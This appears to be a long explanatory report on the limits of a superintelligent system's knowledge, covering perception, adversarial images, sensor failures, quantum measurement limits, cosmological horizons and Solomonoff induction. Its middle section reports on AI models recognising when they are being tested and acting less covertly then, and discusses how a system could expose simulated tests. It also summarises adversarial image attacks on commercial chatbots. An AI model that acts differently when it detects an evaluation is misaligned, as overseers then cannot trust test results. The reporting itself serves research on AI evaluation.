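The truth-first animal loses here because it ignores every state except the most likely one. The fitness-first animal needs accurate odds for all the states to calculate its averages, unless it has a shortcut that gives the same answers. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* describes the case without shortcuts as "fitness needs truth". So the winner may represent the world more accurately than the loser, which makes the theorem weak support for Hoffman's conclusion.

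*On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) objects that the result is circular because it amounts to saying that evolution favours whatever improves fitness. Other critics have changed the assumptions. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (2026) cites a family of counterexamples in which usefulness pushes perception towards the truth. It also cites a 2022 study in which Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues used evolutionary simulations to argue that creatures with changing goals need accurate perception if their senses can't change with those goals. For example, a sense that reports only how good a place is for drinking is little use to an animal that now needs shade.

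The theorem has little bearing on most designed sensors, because engineers, rather than natural selection, decide what a thermometer measures. But animals and machines both have to trade accuracy against processing. *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) models organisms that are penalized both for their errors and for the processing needed to avoid them. As organisms process information more efficiently, finer distinctions become worthwhile. A superintelligent system that computes efficiently and has many different goals would therefore have good reason to perceive accurately. Today's trained networks are more like Hoffman's animals, because training keeps whatever features improve the score.

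### Images that fool machines

Some of those features make image classifiers easy to fool. An attacker takes a photograph that a network labels correctly and makes many tiny changes to its pixels that all push the network towards a wrong answer. The altered photograph, called an adversarial example, looks the same to people, but the network may now label an elephant as a clock with high confidence.

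Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. By their main measure, real photographs of one kind of object vary along only about 10 dimensions. The images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to that kind vary along about 3,060, and most of them look like noise to people. The images the network confidently classifies as cats fill so much of the space that any picture of a dog is close to one of them.

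Among 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had regions with fewer dimensions. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because training a network to resist attacks could cause both the resistance and the fewer dimensions. Even in the most robust networks, the regions had about 250 dimensions.

Engineers' main defence is to include adversarial examples in the training data. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 networks trained this way with undefended ones. The most robust network on CIFAR-10 labelled 93.6 percent of ordinary images correctly but only 75.28 percent of images under attack. The best undefended network gets 99.5 percent of ordinary images right, so the defence also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Salvatore and colleagues point out that scores under attack are upper bounds, since nobody can try every possible attack.

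Resisting attacks doesn't make a network see images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four robust networks on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The best scored 79.7 percent on ordinary images and 62.3 percent under attack. They then generated 1,008 images on which two of the networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched people's choices only about half the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86 percent of the time.

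The two networks always gave opposite answers, so their scores had to average 50 percent, which makes that figure weaker evidence against them than it seems. The main finding is that none of the four stood out. A fairer comparison used 17 other networks that had not been used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time, whereas people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time.

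Commercial chatbots have the same weakness. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that subtle changes to images misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts at two types of attack, success rates ranged from 22 to 100 percent across six models. The chatbots honestly described what they had wrongly perceived, so training them to be more honest would not have helped.

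Images altered to fool neural networks can also influence people. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People favoured the version that networks scored as more cat-like, but only by about 3 to 7 percentage points. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found near-chance agreement between people and networks on other adversarial images after controlling for details such as which labels people could choose from.

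Human vision resists most of the attacks that fool today's networks, so a superintelligent system could presumably do at least as well. It might not resist all of them. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that any classifier of complex images, human or machine, will have some adversarial examples if it ever makes mistakes on noisy images.

### Sensors that fail together

A network's confidence is a poor guide to whether it has misread an image, so a system needs something else to check its perceptions against. One solution is to use several sensors. Suppose an aircraft has three identical airspeed probes, each of which independently fails on one flight in 100, and its computer uses the reading that most of them agree on. That reading can be wrong only if at least two probes fail, which happens on about three flights in 10,000.

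If ice also blocks all three probes in the same way on one flight in 1,000, the majority is wrong on about 13 flights in 10,000. When ice blocks them, the probes agree with each other, so comparing them raises no alarm. Using five probes would almost eliminate the errors caused by independent failures, but not those caused by ice.

As with Regnault's thermometers, agreement between sensors means little if they could all make the same mistake. Asking four chatbots about a suspicious image is a weaker check than it seems, because Zhang and colleagues' altered images fooled commercial models from four companies. Zhang's team made the images using publicly available models, without access to the commercial models' inner workings.

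A radar would be a better check on a camera, since changing a picture's pixels doesn't change a radar echo. The two could still share a clock, a power supply or a program that combines their readings. A superintelligent system could find many such connections that human engineers would miss.

### Telling a test from the real world

The designer of a simulated environment can make all of a system's sensors wrong at once. AI developers test their systems in such environments and want to know whether the systems notice, because a system that notices a test may behave differently in it. The ability to tell a test from ordinary use is called evaluation awareness.

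In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen test record as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and for each of the three commercial developers, the newest model scored highest.

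These measurements have errors too. Li and colleagues found that their models tended to rate real sessions as more natural when they came from a Claude model, and that using the wrong questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08. They also asked the models directly, so the scores are closer to the most that models can notice than to what they notice unprompted.

Even a system with a good score can be unsure about a particular case. Suppose it flags 80 percent of tests and 20 percent of real conversations as tests, for a score of 0.8. If one conversation in 100 is a test, a flagged conversation has only about a 4 percent chance of being one. If half of all conversations are tests, the chance is 80 percent. Like the viewer of the mask, the system has to know how common each possibility is to judge a particular case.

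Noticing a test is also different from acting on it. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, and OpenAI reported that two OpenAI models were less likely to act covertly when they recognised they were being tested. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a compliance gap above 1 percent, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that detection and behaviour can diverge substantially in open models. Test awareness has already affected safety testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test.

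Systems can also make the opposite mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models mistook real systems for simulated ones during part of their evaluations, after the company had told them they were in a simulation.

A more intelligent system would be better at spotting inconsistencies in a test, but testers can remove some of the clues. Li and colleagues discuss one method in which testers take a real conversation, delete the last reply and ask a new model to write it. The researchers found that signs of the original model remained even after regenerating several messages. If the new model had written the earlier replies too, its input could be identical to what it would receive in real use, in which case even a superintelligent model could not detect the test from the input alone.

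A system that can act could also ask for something that the testers would find hard to fake, such as the result of a long calculation or a live view of a busy street. A superintelligent system might expose most human-made simulations this way. If the testers could fake even these answers, it would have to rely on its estimate of how common such tests are.

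## What limits does physics set on measurement?

Even a system that is in the real world and has working sensors gets readings with errors in them. More readings can't correct for a steel ruler that has expanded in the heat, but they do reduce random error. Suppose someone measures a table with such a ruler. Each reading is off by a random amount, typically $\sigma$, and by a fixed amount, $b$. The average of $n$ readings then has a typical (root-mean-square) error of

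$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + b^2}$$

If $\sigma$ is 1 millimetre and $b$ is 0.1 millimetres, the typical error is 0.14 millimetres after 100 readings and 0.10 after 10,000. It stays near 0.10 however many more readings the person takes, because averaging reduces the random error but not the systematic error.

A constant shift can't be detected from the readings alone. It moves them all equally, so their scatter reveals only the size of $\sigma$. After a million readings, someone who looked only at the scatter would claim an accuracy of 0.001 millimetres when the error was actually 0.1 millimetres.

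### Hunting for a bias

To find a systematic error, people have to change whatever might be causing it. Physicists have done this for more than 225 years with the gravitational constant, or "big G", which sets the strength of gravity. Recent measurements differ by about one part in 10,000, which is too much for routine error to explain. In April 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described a ten-year attempt to find out why. A team led by Stephan Schlamminger repeated a French experiment from 2007, using the original apparatus with some modifications (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026, *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST*).

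In the apparatus, four heavy cylinders attract four smaller ones that hang from a thin metal ribbon, and the ribbon twists. The team measured the pull from the amount of twist and also from the voltage needed to stop the twisting, since an error in reading the angle would not affect the voltage in the same way. They ran the experiment with copper cylinders and then sapphire ones, in case the material mattered, and got nearly identical results.

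Schlamminger also worried that he might unconsciously steer his result towards the French one. A colleague therefore subtracted a secret number from the recorded weights of some of the cylinders and sealed the number in an envelope. Schlamminger nearly opened the envelope in 2022, but realised that he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He opened it in July 2024. After two more years of analysis, the team's value was 0.0235 percent below the French one, and nobody has explained the difference.

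At least one of the two results probably contains an error that its authors looked for and missed. A superintelligent system could reduce such errors by building many instruments with different designs. If 25 instruments had independent biases of about 0.1 millimetres each, averaging their readings would cut the bias to about 0.02 millimetres. This works because a bias that differs between instruments behaves like random error. Any bias common to all 25 would remain, as with the iced-up airspeed probes.

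### What the uncertainty relation says

No known law stops engineers from making the error in a single position measurement smaller and smaller. Quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light at small scales, does limit how well anyone can predict position and momentum (mass times velocity) together. In 1927 Earle Kennard proved that

$$\sigma_x \, \sigma_p \geq \frac{\hbar}{2}$$

Here $\sigma_x$ is the spread in an object's position, $\sigma_p$ is the spread in its momentum and $\hbar$ is a constant of nature, about $1.05 \times 10^{-34}$ joule-seconds.

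If a physicist prepares a million electrons in exactly the same way, then measures the position of half and the momentum of the other half, Kennard's inequality implies that at least one set of results will be spread out, however she prepares the electrons. This is true even though she never measures both quantities on the same electron and each measurement can be as accurate as she likes.

Kennard's inequality doesn't prove that measuring a particle's position disturbs its momentum, although people often explain it that way. That is a separate claim, which Werner Heisenberg made in his original argument, also from 1927. To see an electron sharply, a microscope needs light of short wavelength, which gives the electron a large and unpredictable kick. *Heisenberg's Uncertainty Principle* (Busch, Heinonen and Lahti, 2006) distinguishes three relations: one for the spreads, one for the errors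 when someone measures both quantities together, and one for the disturbance. The third is still in dispute. Masanao Ozawa showed in 2003 that the product of error and disturbance, as he defined them, can be as small as you like. Busch, Lahti and Werner used other definitions in 2013 and proved that the product has a lower bound above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Uncertainty Principle* (2001) finds neither set of definitions fully satisfactory.

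Heisenberg also accepted that the relation "does not hold for the past". If a physicist knows an electron's velocity and then measures its position exactly, she can calculate where it was before the measurement and assign it both a position and a momentum at that earlier time. She can't use those values to predict what it will do next, because the measurement has changed its momentum by an unknown amount. Laplace's demon needs both values for the present, but according to quantum mechanics no one can obtain them.

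The limit is tiny for everyday objects. For a one-gram ball located to within the width of an atom, about $10^{-10}$ metres, the smallest possible spread in velocity is

$$\sigma_v = \frac{\hbar}{2m\sigma_x} = \frac{1.05 \times 10^{-34}}{2 \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-10}} \approx 5 \times 10^{-22} \text{ metres per second}$$

At that speed the ball would drift about a quarter of a millimetre in the age of the universe. For an electron located just as precisely, the spread in velocity is nearly 600 kilometres per second, so a second later it could be almost anywhere within hundreds of kilometres.

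Quantum uncertainty matters for large objects only when something amplifies it. A Geiger counter does this by turning the decay of a single atom into an audible click, which can then affect what a person does. Some natural systems also amplify small differences, which makes them hard to forecast.

### A limit that physicists got around

Some quantum limits depend on how people make the measurement. Suppose a physicist wants to know whether a mass has moved, so she measures its position twice. If the first measurement is accurate to $\Delta x$, it gives the mass an unpredictable kick, and after a time $t$ the kick has added about $\hbar t / (2m\Delta x)$ to the uncertainty in position. A sharper first measurement makes the second less predictable. The best compromise makes the two uncertainties equal:

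$$\Delta x = \sqrt{\frac{\hbar t}{2m}}$$

The standard quantum limit on measuring the position of a ten-kilogram mass over a hundredth of a second is about $2 \times 10^{-19}$ metres, less than a thousandth of the width of a proton.

That is small enough to ignore almost everywhere except in gravitational-wave detectors such as LIGO. These use laser light to detect tiny movements of 40-kilogram mirrors at the ends of arms four kilometres long. Photons, the particles of light, arrive at random times, which blurs the reading. A stronger laser reduces the blur because the randomness averages out over more photons. But photons also push on the mirrors at random, and a stronger laser increases this disturbance. With ordinary laser light, no choice of power gets the total quantum noise below the standard quantum limit.

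*Quantum limits in interferometric measurements* explains how squeezed light can exceed the standard quantum limit, which physicists had "generally admitted" was the ultimate sensitivity. The photons in squeezed light come in correlated pairs, which lowers one kind of noise and raises another. This doesn't violate the uncertainty relation, which sets a minimum only for the product of the two.

To reduce blur at high frequencies and random pushing at low ones, LIGO's engineers built a filter cavity, a 300-metre chamber between mirrors that changes which noise the light suppresses depending on the frequency. *Squeezing the quantum noise of a gravitational-wave detector* (Jia, Xu et al., 2024) reports that the quantum noise in the Louisiana detector fell below the standard quantum limit between 35 and 75 hertz. It was furthest below the limit near 50 hertz, by three decibels, or about 30 percent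 in amplitude. At kilohertz frequencies, where the standard limit is far below the detector's noise, squeezing improved sensitivity by 5.6 decibels, cutting the noise almost in half. An earlier experiment without the filter cavity had brought the noise below the limit between 30 and 50 hertz but made it worse at other frequencies.

These figures cover only the quantum part of the noise. Below 100 hertz, other noise was about twice as large, so the physicists had to infer the quantum part. They estimated the other noise with the squeezing off, assumed it stayed the same with the squeezing on, and subtracted it from the new total. *Macroscopic quantum mechanics in gravitational-wave observatories and beyond* (2022) lists heat in the mirrors and their suspensions, ground vibrations and the control system among the sources of this other noise. Because of it, a detector can have less quantum noise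 than the standard limit and still be unable to measure a signal as small as that limit.

Squeezing could go much further in principle. *Detection of 15 dB Squeezed States of Light* (2024) reports squeezing of 15 decibels, which cuts the noise amplitude to less than a fifth, and states that a source could in theory produce infinite squeezing. The main obstacle is lost photons, because losing one member of a pair destroys the correlation. If a tenth of the light is lost, even perfect squeezing can't cut the noise by more than ten decibels. *Impulse measurements enhanced with squeezed readout light* (2025) finds that the quality of the moving part limits how much squeezing can help certain other sensors, whereas in LIGO squeezing could in principle reduce quantum noise without limit.

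The standard quantum limit turned out to be a limit on measuring with uncorrelated photons. A claim that physics forbids a measurement may therefore apply only to a particular method. A superintelligent system might well get around other limits of this kind, since doing so takes theory and clever design. There is no comparable reason to expect it to get around the uncertainty relation, which follows from the basic mathematics of quantum mechanics.

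### Are quantum outcomes really random?

For many measurements, quantum mechanics gives only probabilities. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that the theory must be incomplete. Physicists can create entangled pairs of particles that always give matching results when measured in the same way, however far apart they are. It is natural to think that the particles carried these results all along, in which case a better theory could predict them.

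John Bell showed in 1964 that this explanation fails, given some plausible assumptions. A later version of his argument is easy to follow. One particle from each pair goes left, where an experimenter uses setting 0 or setting 2. The other goes right, where a second experimenter uses setting 1 or setting 3. Every measurement has two possible results. Suppose that each pair carries a fixed answer for every setting, and consider four conditions:

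- The answers for 0 and 1 agree.
- The answers for 1 and 2 agree.
- The answers for 2 and 3 agree.
- The answers for 0 and 3 disagree.

No pair can satisfy all four, because the first three make the answers for 0 and 3 agree. Every pair therefore breaks at least one condition, so the four failure rates must add up to at least 1. For suitable settings, quantum mechanics predicts that each condition fails about 15 percent of the time, for a total of 0.59. Experiments have repeatedly confirmed the quantum prediction.

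The argument assumes that the setting on one side doesn't affect the result on the other, and that the experimenters' choices are unrelated to the answers the particles carry. If both assumptions are true, the particles don't carry fixed answers.

But a theory could predict measurement results better than quantum mechanics does without predicting them with certainty. *The completeness of quantum theory for predicting measurement outcomes* (2012) gives a toy example in which each particle has an additional hidden property. Someone who knew this property might, for instance, guess a 50–50 result correctly three times in four, while everyone else would be right only half the time.

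Colbeck and Renner (2010), in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power*, argue that no such property exists. They extend the chain of conditions by using more settings. With 100 settings on each side, quantum mechanics predicts that the failure rates add up to only about 0.012. Their proof implies that extra information could raise the success rate of guessing a 50–50 result by at most half that total. That rate is therefore at most 79 percent with two settings per side and 50.6 percent with 100, and the limit approaches 50 percent as the number of settings grows. They also extend the result to other quantum measurements.

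The argument needs quantum mechanics to be exactly right, which no experiment can show. Real equipment weakens the correlations, and the errors add up as more settings are used. If the correlations are 98 percent of their ideal strength, the formula still allows a success rate of about 66 percent, even with the best choice of eight settings per side. The rest of the conclusion depends on trusting the theory beyond the data.

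Colbeck and Renner also assume that experimenters can choose their settings freely, meaning that a choice can be uncorrelated with everything except events it could have influenced without a faster-than-light signal. Ghirardi and Romano (2013), in *About possible extensions of quantum theory*, object that this definition includes a ban on faster-than-light influence, which should not be called free will. Lin (2025), in *On possible extensions of quantum mechanics*, finds a mistake in that criticism but also an unjustified assumption in the original proof. According to Lin, quantum mechanics is guaranteed to give the best possible predictions only when it leaves the outcome completely certain or completely uncertain. The claim is therefore more secure for a quantum coin that lands heads half the time than for one that lands heads 70 percent of the time.

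### Outcomes that are fixed but unknowable

Bohmian mechanics, which Louis de Broglie proposed in the 1920s and David Bohm developed in 1952, violates Colbeck and Renner's assumption. In this theory, every particle always has an exact position, and a wave guides its motion. The starting positions and the wave determine every outcome. Bell's argument does not rule the theory out, because the motion of one particle can depend instantly on what happens to another far away.

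A Bohmian world is deterministic, but no observer inside it could predict its future as Laplace's demon would. Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghì (1992), in *Quantum Equilibrium and the Origin of Absolute Uncertainty*, argue that such observers can't know a particle's position more precisely than its wave allows. When an instrument, itself made of particles, records a position more narrowly, the interaction also changes the wave that describes the particle from then on, so the observer still knows no more than the new wave allows. A superintelligent system is made of particles too, so on this view it would give the same odds as a human physicist.

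Some supporters of the theory think the limit could have exceptions. Observers' ignorance depends on particles being distributed in a particular way, which physicists call quantum equilibrium. Valentini (2019), in *Foundations of statistical mechanics and the status of the Born rule*, argues that matter merely happens to be in this state now, and that access to matter in some other state would let people violate the uncertainty principle. If he is right, a superintelligent system would have reason to search for such matter, though nobody has found any.

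The many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s, has no randomness and no hidden positions. When a physicist measures a quantum coin, the world splits into branches, and she sees heads in one and tails in another. Someone who knew the complete quantum state could calculate every branch. But the physicist can't find out beforehand which result she will see, because a version of her will see each one. Philosophers still argue about what it means to call one result more likely than another when both happen.

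These interpretations differ on whether chance is part of the world, but a predictor faces the same practical limit under each of them. Without a discovery like the one Valentini hopes for, a superintelligent system would predict a fair quantum coin correctly about half the time. Uncertainty about the coin is therefore irreducible in this report's sense, even if a demon outside the world could remove it.

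The quantum randomness of single events often becomes negligible in large totals. Nobody can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but in a sample of $10^{20}$ atoms, the number that decay within one half-life will typically differ from half by only about one part in ten billion.

### Signals that never arrive

Some facts are out of reach even though measuring them would be easy for someone in the right place. The universe is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Light from a distant galaxy moves towards us at speed $c$ while the space in between stretches. If the universe expanded at a constant exponential rate $H$, the remaining distance $d$ would change at the rate

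$$\frac{dd}{dt} = Hd - c$$

If the expansion rate $H$ were constant, light sent from any distance $d$ greater than $c/H$ would never reach us, because the distance left to cover would keep growing. The boundary beyond which signals sent now will never reach us is called the event horizon. In our universe, $H$ isn't exactly constant, and the event horizon is roughly 16 billion light years away.

*Expanding Confusion* distinguishes the event horizon from the particle horizon, which is the present distance to the farthest things we can see, about 46 billion light years. Many galaxies that astronomers can see as they were long ago now lie beyond the event horizon, so even a better telescope could never show what is happening in them now.

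A superintelligent system could not learn about events beyond its cosmological horizon by asking an observer closer to them. *A Thousand Problems in Cosmology* (2013) poses a riddle about whether two observers who can each see things the other can't could share that information. A relayed message can't travel faster than light, so if it reached us, light from the original event could have reached us too. The system could send a probe across the horizon, but the probe could not send data back.

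The event horizon depends on how the universe will expand in the future, which physicists don't know for certain. An eternal universe that didn't expand would have no event horizon, so an observer who waited long enough could receive a signal from anywhere.

### Records that no longer exist

Past events on Earth are a harder case because their traces did reach our surroundings. Suppose someone in 1600 said a sentence that nobody wrote down. The sound warmed the air very slightly, and that air has since mixed with the rest of the atmosphere. The known laws of physics don't seem to destroy information, so a demon that knew the exact present state could work backwards to the sentence. A physical system would have to measure an enormous number of molecules far more precisely than any instrument can, and small errors would grow as it ran the calculation back in time.

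Some of the traces have also left the Earth. If the speaker stood outdoors, part of the light that reflected off their lips went into space and is now more than 400 light years away. No probe can catch up with it, so even a perfect survey of the Earth would miss whatever information only that light carries.

But some information that seems lost still exists and can be recovered with the right method. In 1572 Tycho Brahe watched a star explode, centuries before anyone could analyse its light in detail. Some of that light bounced off distant dust and took a longer route to Earth, where astronomers observed it in 2008 and worked out what type of explosion it was. Researchers have also used X-ray scans and machine learning to read parts of scrolls that a volcano burned nearly two thousand years ago. A superintelligent system would probably recover many more records like these. It could also suggest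 likely words for the sentence from 1600, based on what it knew about the speaker and the language of the time, but it would have no way to check them.

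## How much could a perfect reasoner learn from a few observations?

A system that can't recover a lost sentence might still learn a great deal from the traces that survive. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* is the best-known argument that we underuse the data we already have.

### A message in the stars

In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140 on our scale, and stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second. People treat each change as a bit, a 0 or 1. The changes stop after about a month and a half, when people have 4,194,304 bits. The bits come in groups of 32. Each group closely resembles the one before it and the one 512 places earlier, so people conclude they have received a grid with 512 columns and 256 rows.

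After years of work, people are left with two theories. Either the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, or it is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. A second grid arrives ten years later, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory. The third grid shows how motions speed up and slow down, which forces a major revision. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. To avoid fooling themselves, they show bright students only the first 32 rows of a grid, then check how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

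Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used very little of the information in his data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "under direct consideration" by the third frame, though perhaps not as the hypothesis it thought most likely. He adds that it might even guess the theory from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

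The story itself isn't evidence, because its author decided that the grids would follow simple laws and that people would find them. But Yudkowsky also gives a mathematical argument. He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data, and says that one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that every remaining hypothesis predicts the next bit with certainty, and that hypotheses with a total probability of $p$ predict a 1. A 1 eliminates $1-p$ of the probability, and a 0 eliminates $p$. The expected amount is

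$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p) \leq \frac{1}{2}$$

A surprising bit can eliminate much more than half, but surprising bits are rare.

This limit would let a perfect reasoner learn a lot from little data. Twenty ideal bits could pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones, and a 640-by-480 webcam picture with 24 bits per pixel contains more than seven million bits. Most of the picture's bits are far from ideal, though. Yudkowsky grants that a repetitive message holds no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

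### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky's standard for making full use of data is Solomonoff induction, an ideal learning method that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program that takes $k$ bits to write starts with a weight of $2^{-k}$, so each extra bit of length halves the weight. The method discards any program whose output disagrees with the data, then combines the remaining programs' predictions of what comes next in proportion to their weights.

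For example, suppose that only three programs exist.

| Program's output | Length | Share of the weight at the start | Share after the digits 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 forever | 8 bits | 79.9% | 0% |
| 01 forever | 10 bits | 20.0% | 99.6% |
| 01 four times, then 1 forever | 18 bits | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The second digit rules out the first program. If the next six digits are 010101, the relative weights of the two remaining programs don't change, because both predict those digits. The two programs predict different ninth digits, and the method gives a 99.6 percent chance that it will be 0. That probability comes entirely from the lengths of the programs. If the ninth digit is 1, the longest program gets all the weight.

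The real method includes infinitely many programs, but if one of them generates the data, that program's length limits how many mistakes the method can make. Suppose the program is $k$ bits long. The probability that the method assigns to the whole correct sequence can never fall below the program's starting weight, $2^{-k}$. Each time the method gives the correct next digit a probability of one half or less, it at least halves the probability of the sequence, so this can happen at most $k$ times. If a 10,000-bit program generated everything a system observed, the system would make at most 10,000 such mistakes, however long it observed.

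No physical system can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because some programs run forever without printing another digit and no general method can identify all of them. A superintelligent system could only approximate it, although it might do this much better than people do.

The guarantee also covers only the data the system later receives. A system that saw only falling apples could learn to predict them almost perfectly and still know nothing about Mercury's orbit.

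### What a webcam can't see

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a reply to Yudkowsky, a computational physicist who writes as titotal agrees that a system could learn a lot from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the marks near its centre shift further than those near its edge, which suggests a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame can reveal acceleration. An apple that falls 4.9 centimetres in a tenth of a second and another 14.7 in the next tenth is gaining speed at 9.8 metres per second every second.

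But the returns diminish fast because the frames are so alike. Once a system knows the apple's acceleration is constant, the 21st frame adds little to the first 20. More pixels don't necessarily help either. titotal points out that in a dark room with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera records hardly more than a Game Boy camera does.

A falling apple also reveals very little about what causes the fall. According to Newton, all masses attract each other, so two apples that fall side by side should drift together. titotal considers two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart, and gives their acceleration towards each other as $2 \times 10^{-12}$ metres per second squared. The correct figure is more than ten times as large:

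$$a = \frac{Gm}{r^2} = \frac{6.67 \times 10^{-11} \times 0.1}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-11} \text{ metres per second squared}$$

Left alone in empty space, the apples would therefore meet in a little over a day, whereas titotal says five days. Even with this correction, the webcam couldn't detect the attraction. If its picture covers a height of one metre with 1,000 pixels, each apple moves about $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ metres towards the other while falling that metre, or roughly three billionths of a pixel. The force of a gentle breeze on an apple is several billion times greater than the other apple's pull.

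titotal concludes that the video counts against Newtonian gravity. That goes too far, since Newton's theory also predicts that nobody will see the apples attract each other. But simpler theories predict the same video. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, objects might accelerate naturally unless something stops them, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall with Newton's law, the system would have to suppose that there is an unseen object below the picture, about $10^{25}$ times as massive as anything in view.

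Even a system that guessed that masses attract each other couldn't find out how the attraction depends on distance. Over a fall of one metre, the Earth's pull grows by about three parts in ten million under Newton's inverse-square law and about five parts in ten million under an inverse-cube law. Newton's theory and Einstein's differ even less, by around one part in a billion near the Earth's surface.

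Astronomers found those differences in Mercury's orbit, which slowly turns by more than Newton's theory predicts. titotal puts the unexplained part at 38 arcseconds a century, but Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) gives the usual figure of about 43, roughly a hundredth of a degree. Astronomers needed long records of precise telescope observations to detect it. The webcam video couldn't reveal either figure unless astronomical data appeared in the background.

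In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between ordinary objects with lead balls and a twisting wire, much as Schlamminger's team later did with cylinders and a ribbon. He kept the apparatus in a closed room and watched it through a telescope from outside, so that his body heat wouldn't stir the air. titotal argues that nobody performs this kind of experiment by accident. It has to isolate one influence and make it large enough to see. The characters in Yudkowsky's story also use experiments. They eventually get access to the aliens' physics papers and learn far more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did.

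titotal ends with a trick. The essay opens with a picture of an apple and a picture of grass and invites readers to work out how a superintelligence might derive general relativity from them. Both turn out to be computer graphics, and neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity was in the software that produced them. A system that confidently inferred either theory from these pictures would have been wrong about how they came to exist. The trick doesn't show that a picture of a real apple would contain no clues. It does show that the system would have to consider artists and simulations among the possible sources, as with the sceptical arguments about brains in vats.

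### What counts as considering a theory?

titotal argues against a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. On titotal's reading, the system would give Newton's theory a high probability after three frames, and would give general relativity a fairly high one after a single frame of an apple and another of grass. Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be under consideration.

That defence can make the claim trivial, because Solomonoff induction considers every computable theory before it has seen any data. titotal notes that a monkey at a typewriter could produce the equations of gravity without having deduced them. The claim is interesting only if the frames raise general relativity's probability enough for the system to act on it, for example by designing a test. Yudkowsky also seems to assume that Newton's theory would be the leading hypothesis, so titotal's simpler rival theories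 are a problem for Yudkowsky's argument.

A better defence relies on how compactly people can write down the laws of physics. Einstein's main equation fits on one line:

$$G_{\mu\nu} = \frac{8\pi G}{c^4} T_{\mu\nu}$$

The symbols stand for a lot of mathematics, but a program that defined them all might still be far shorter than a single picture. Solomonoff induction also ignores how long a program takes to run, so it doesn't penalise general relativity for being hard to calculate with. But Newton's law of gravity is shorter than general relativity, and a rule that everything falls with the same constant acceleration is even shorter.

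Einstein's route to general relativity supports Yudkowsky to some extent. One of titotal's alternatives to Newtonian gravity is an accelerating spaceship, and Einstein started from much the same idea. He imagined a physicist in an accelerating lift in space, and realised that the physicist could not tell the acceleration from gravity from inside the lift. Apples of different masses falling at the same rate are evidence for that idea. But Einstein also knew about electricity, magnetism and the constant speed of light, and a webcam video of a falling apple reveals little about any of them.

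Defenders of the claim therefore look beyond the fall to the rest of the picture. Shadows indicate where the light comes from, and coloured fringes show that a lens bends red and blue light differently. Apples and grass could not exist without chemistry, which depends on quantum mechanics. Physicists have also shown that any quantum theory in which a certain kind of particle carries gravity must agree with general relativity when gravity is weak. A system that worked out quantum mechanics from the light and texture might then find Einstein's theory more natural than Newton's. titotal replies that a webcam measures light through only three colour filters, and that a system with no idea what temperature is couldn't do much with the colours it recovered.

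A hypothesis also has to include more than the laws. It is a program that outputs pixels, so it needs bits to specify the camera, the lighting, the shape of the apple and the setting. Suppose a rule of constant acceleration takes 100 bits and the real laws of matter, light and gravity take 3,000. If a program for each needs another 50,000 bits to turn the laws into pixels, and both programs output the same pixels, the one with the simple rule starts with $2^{2{,}900}$ times as much weight and keeps that advantage however long the video lasts.

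The real laws could still have more weight than the simple rule if they made the rest of the program shorter. If they explained the gloss on the apple's skin and the veins in the grass, and so saved 5,000 bits of description, they would have $2^{2{,}100}$ times as much weight. Nobody has calculated how many bits the laws of physics would save in describing a real video, so the question remains unsettled. General relativity has the weakest case because it makes no visible difference to anything in the picture. The system would have to favor it for its elegance, or because the system's other theories required it.

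### Laws that the data can't separate

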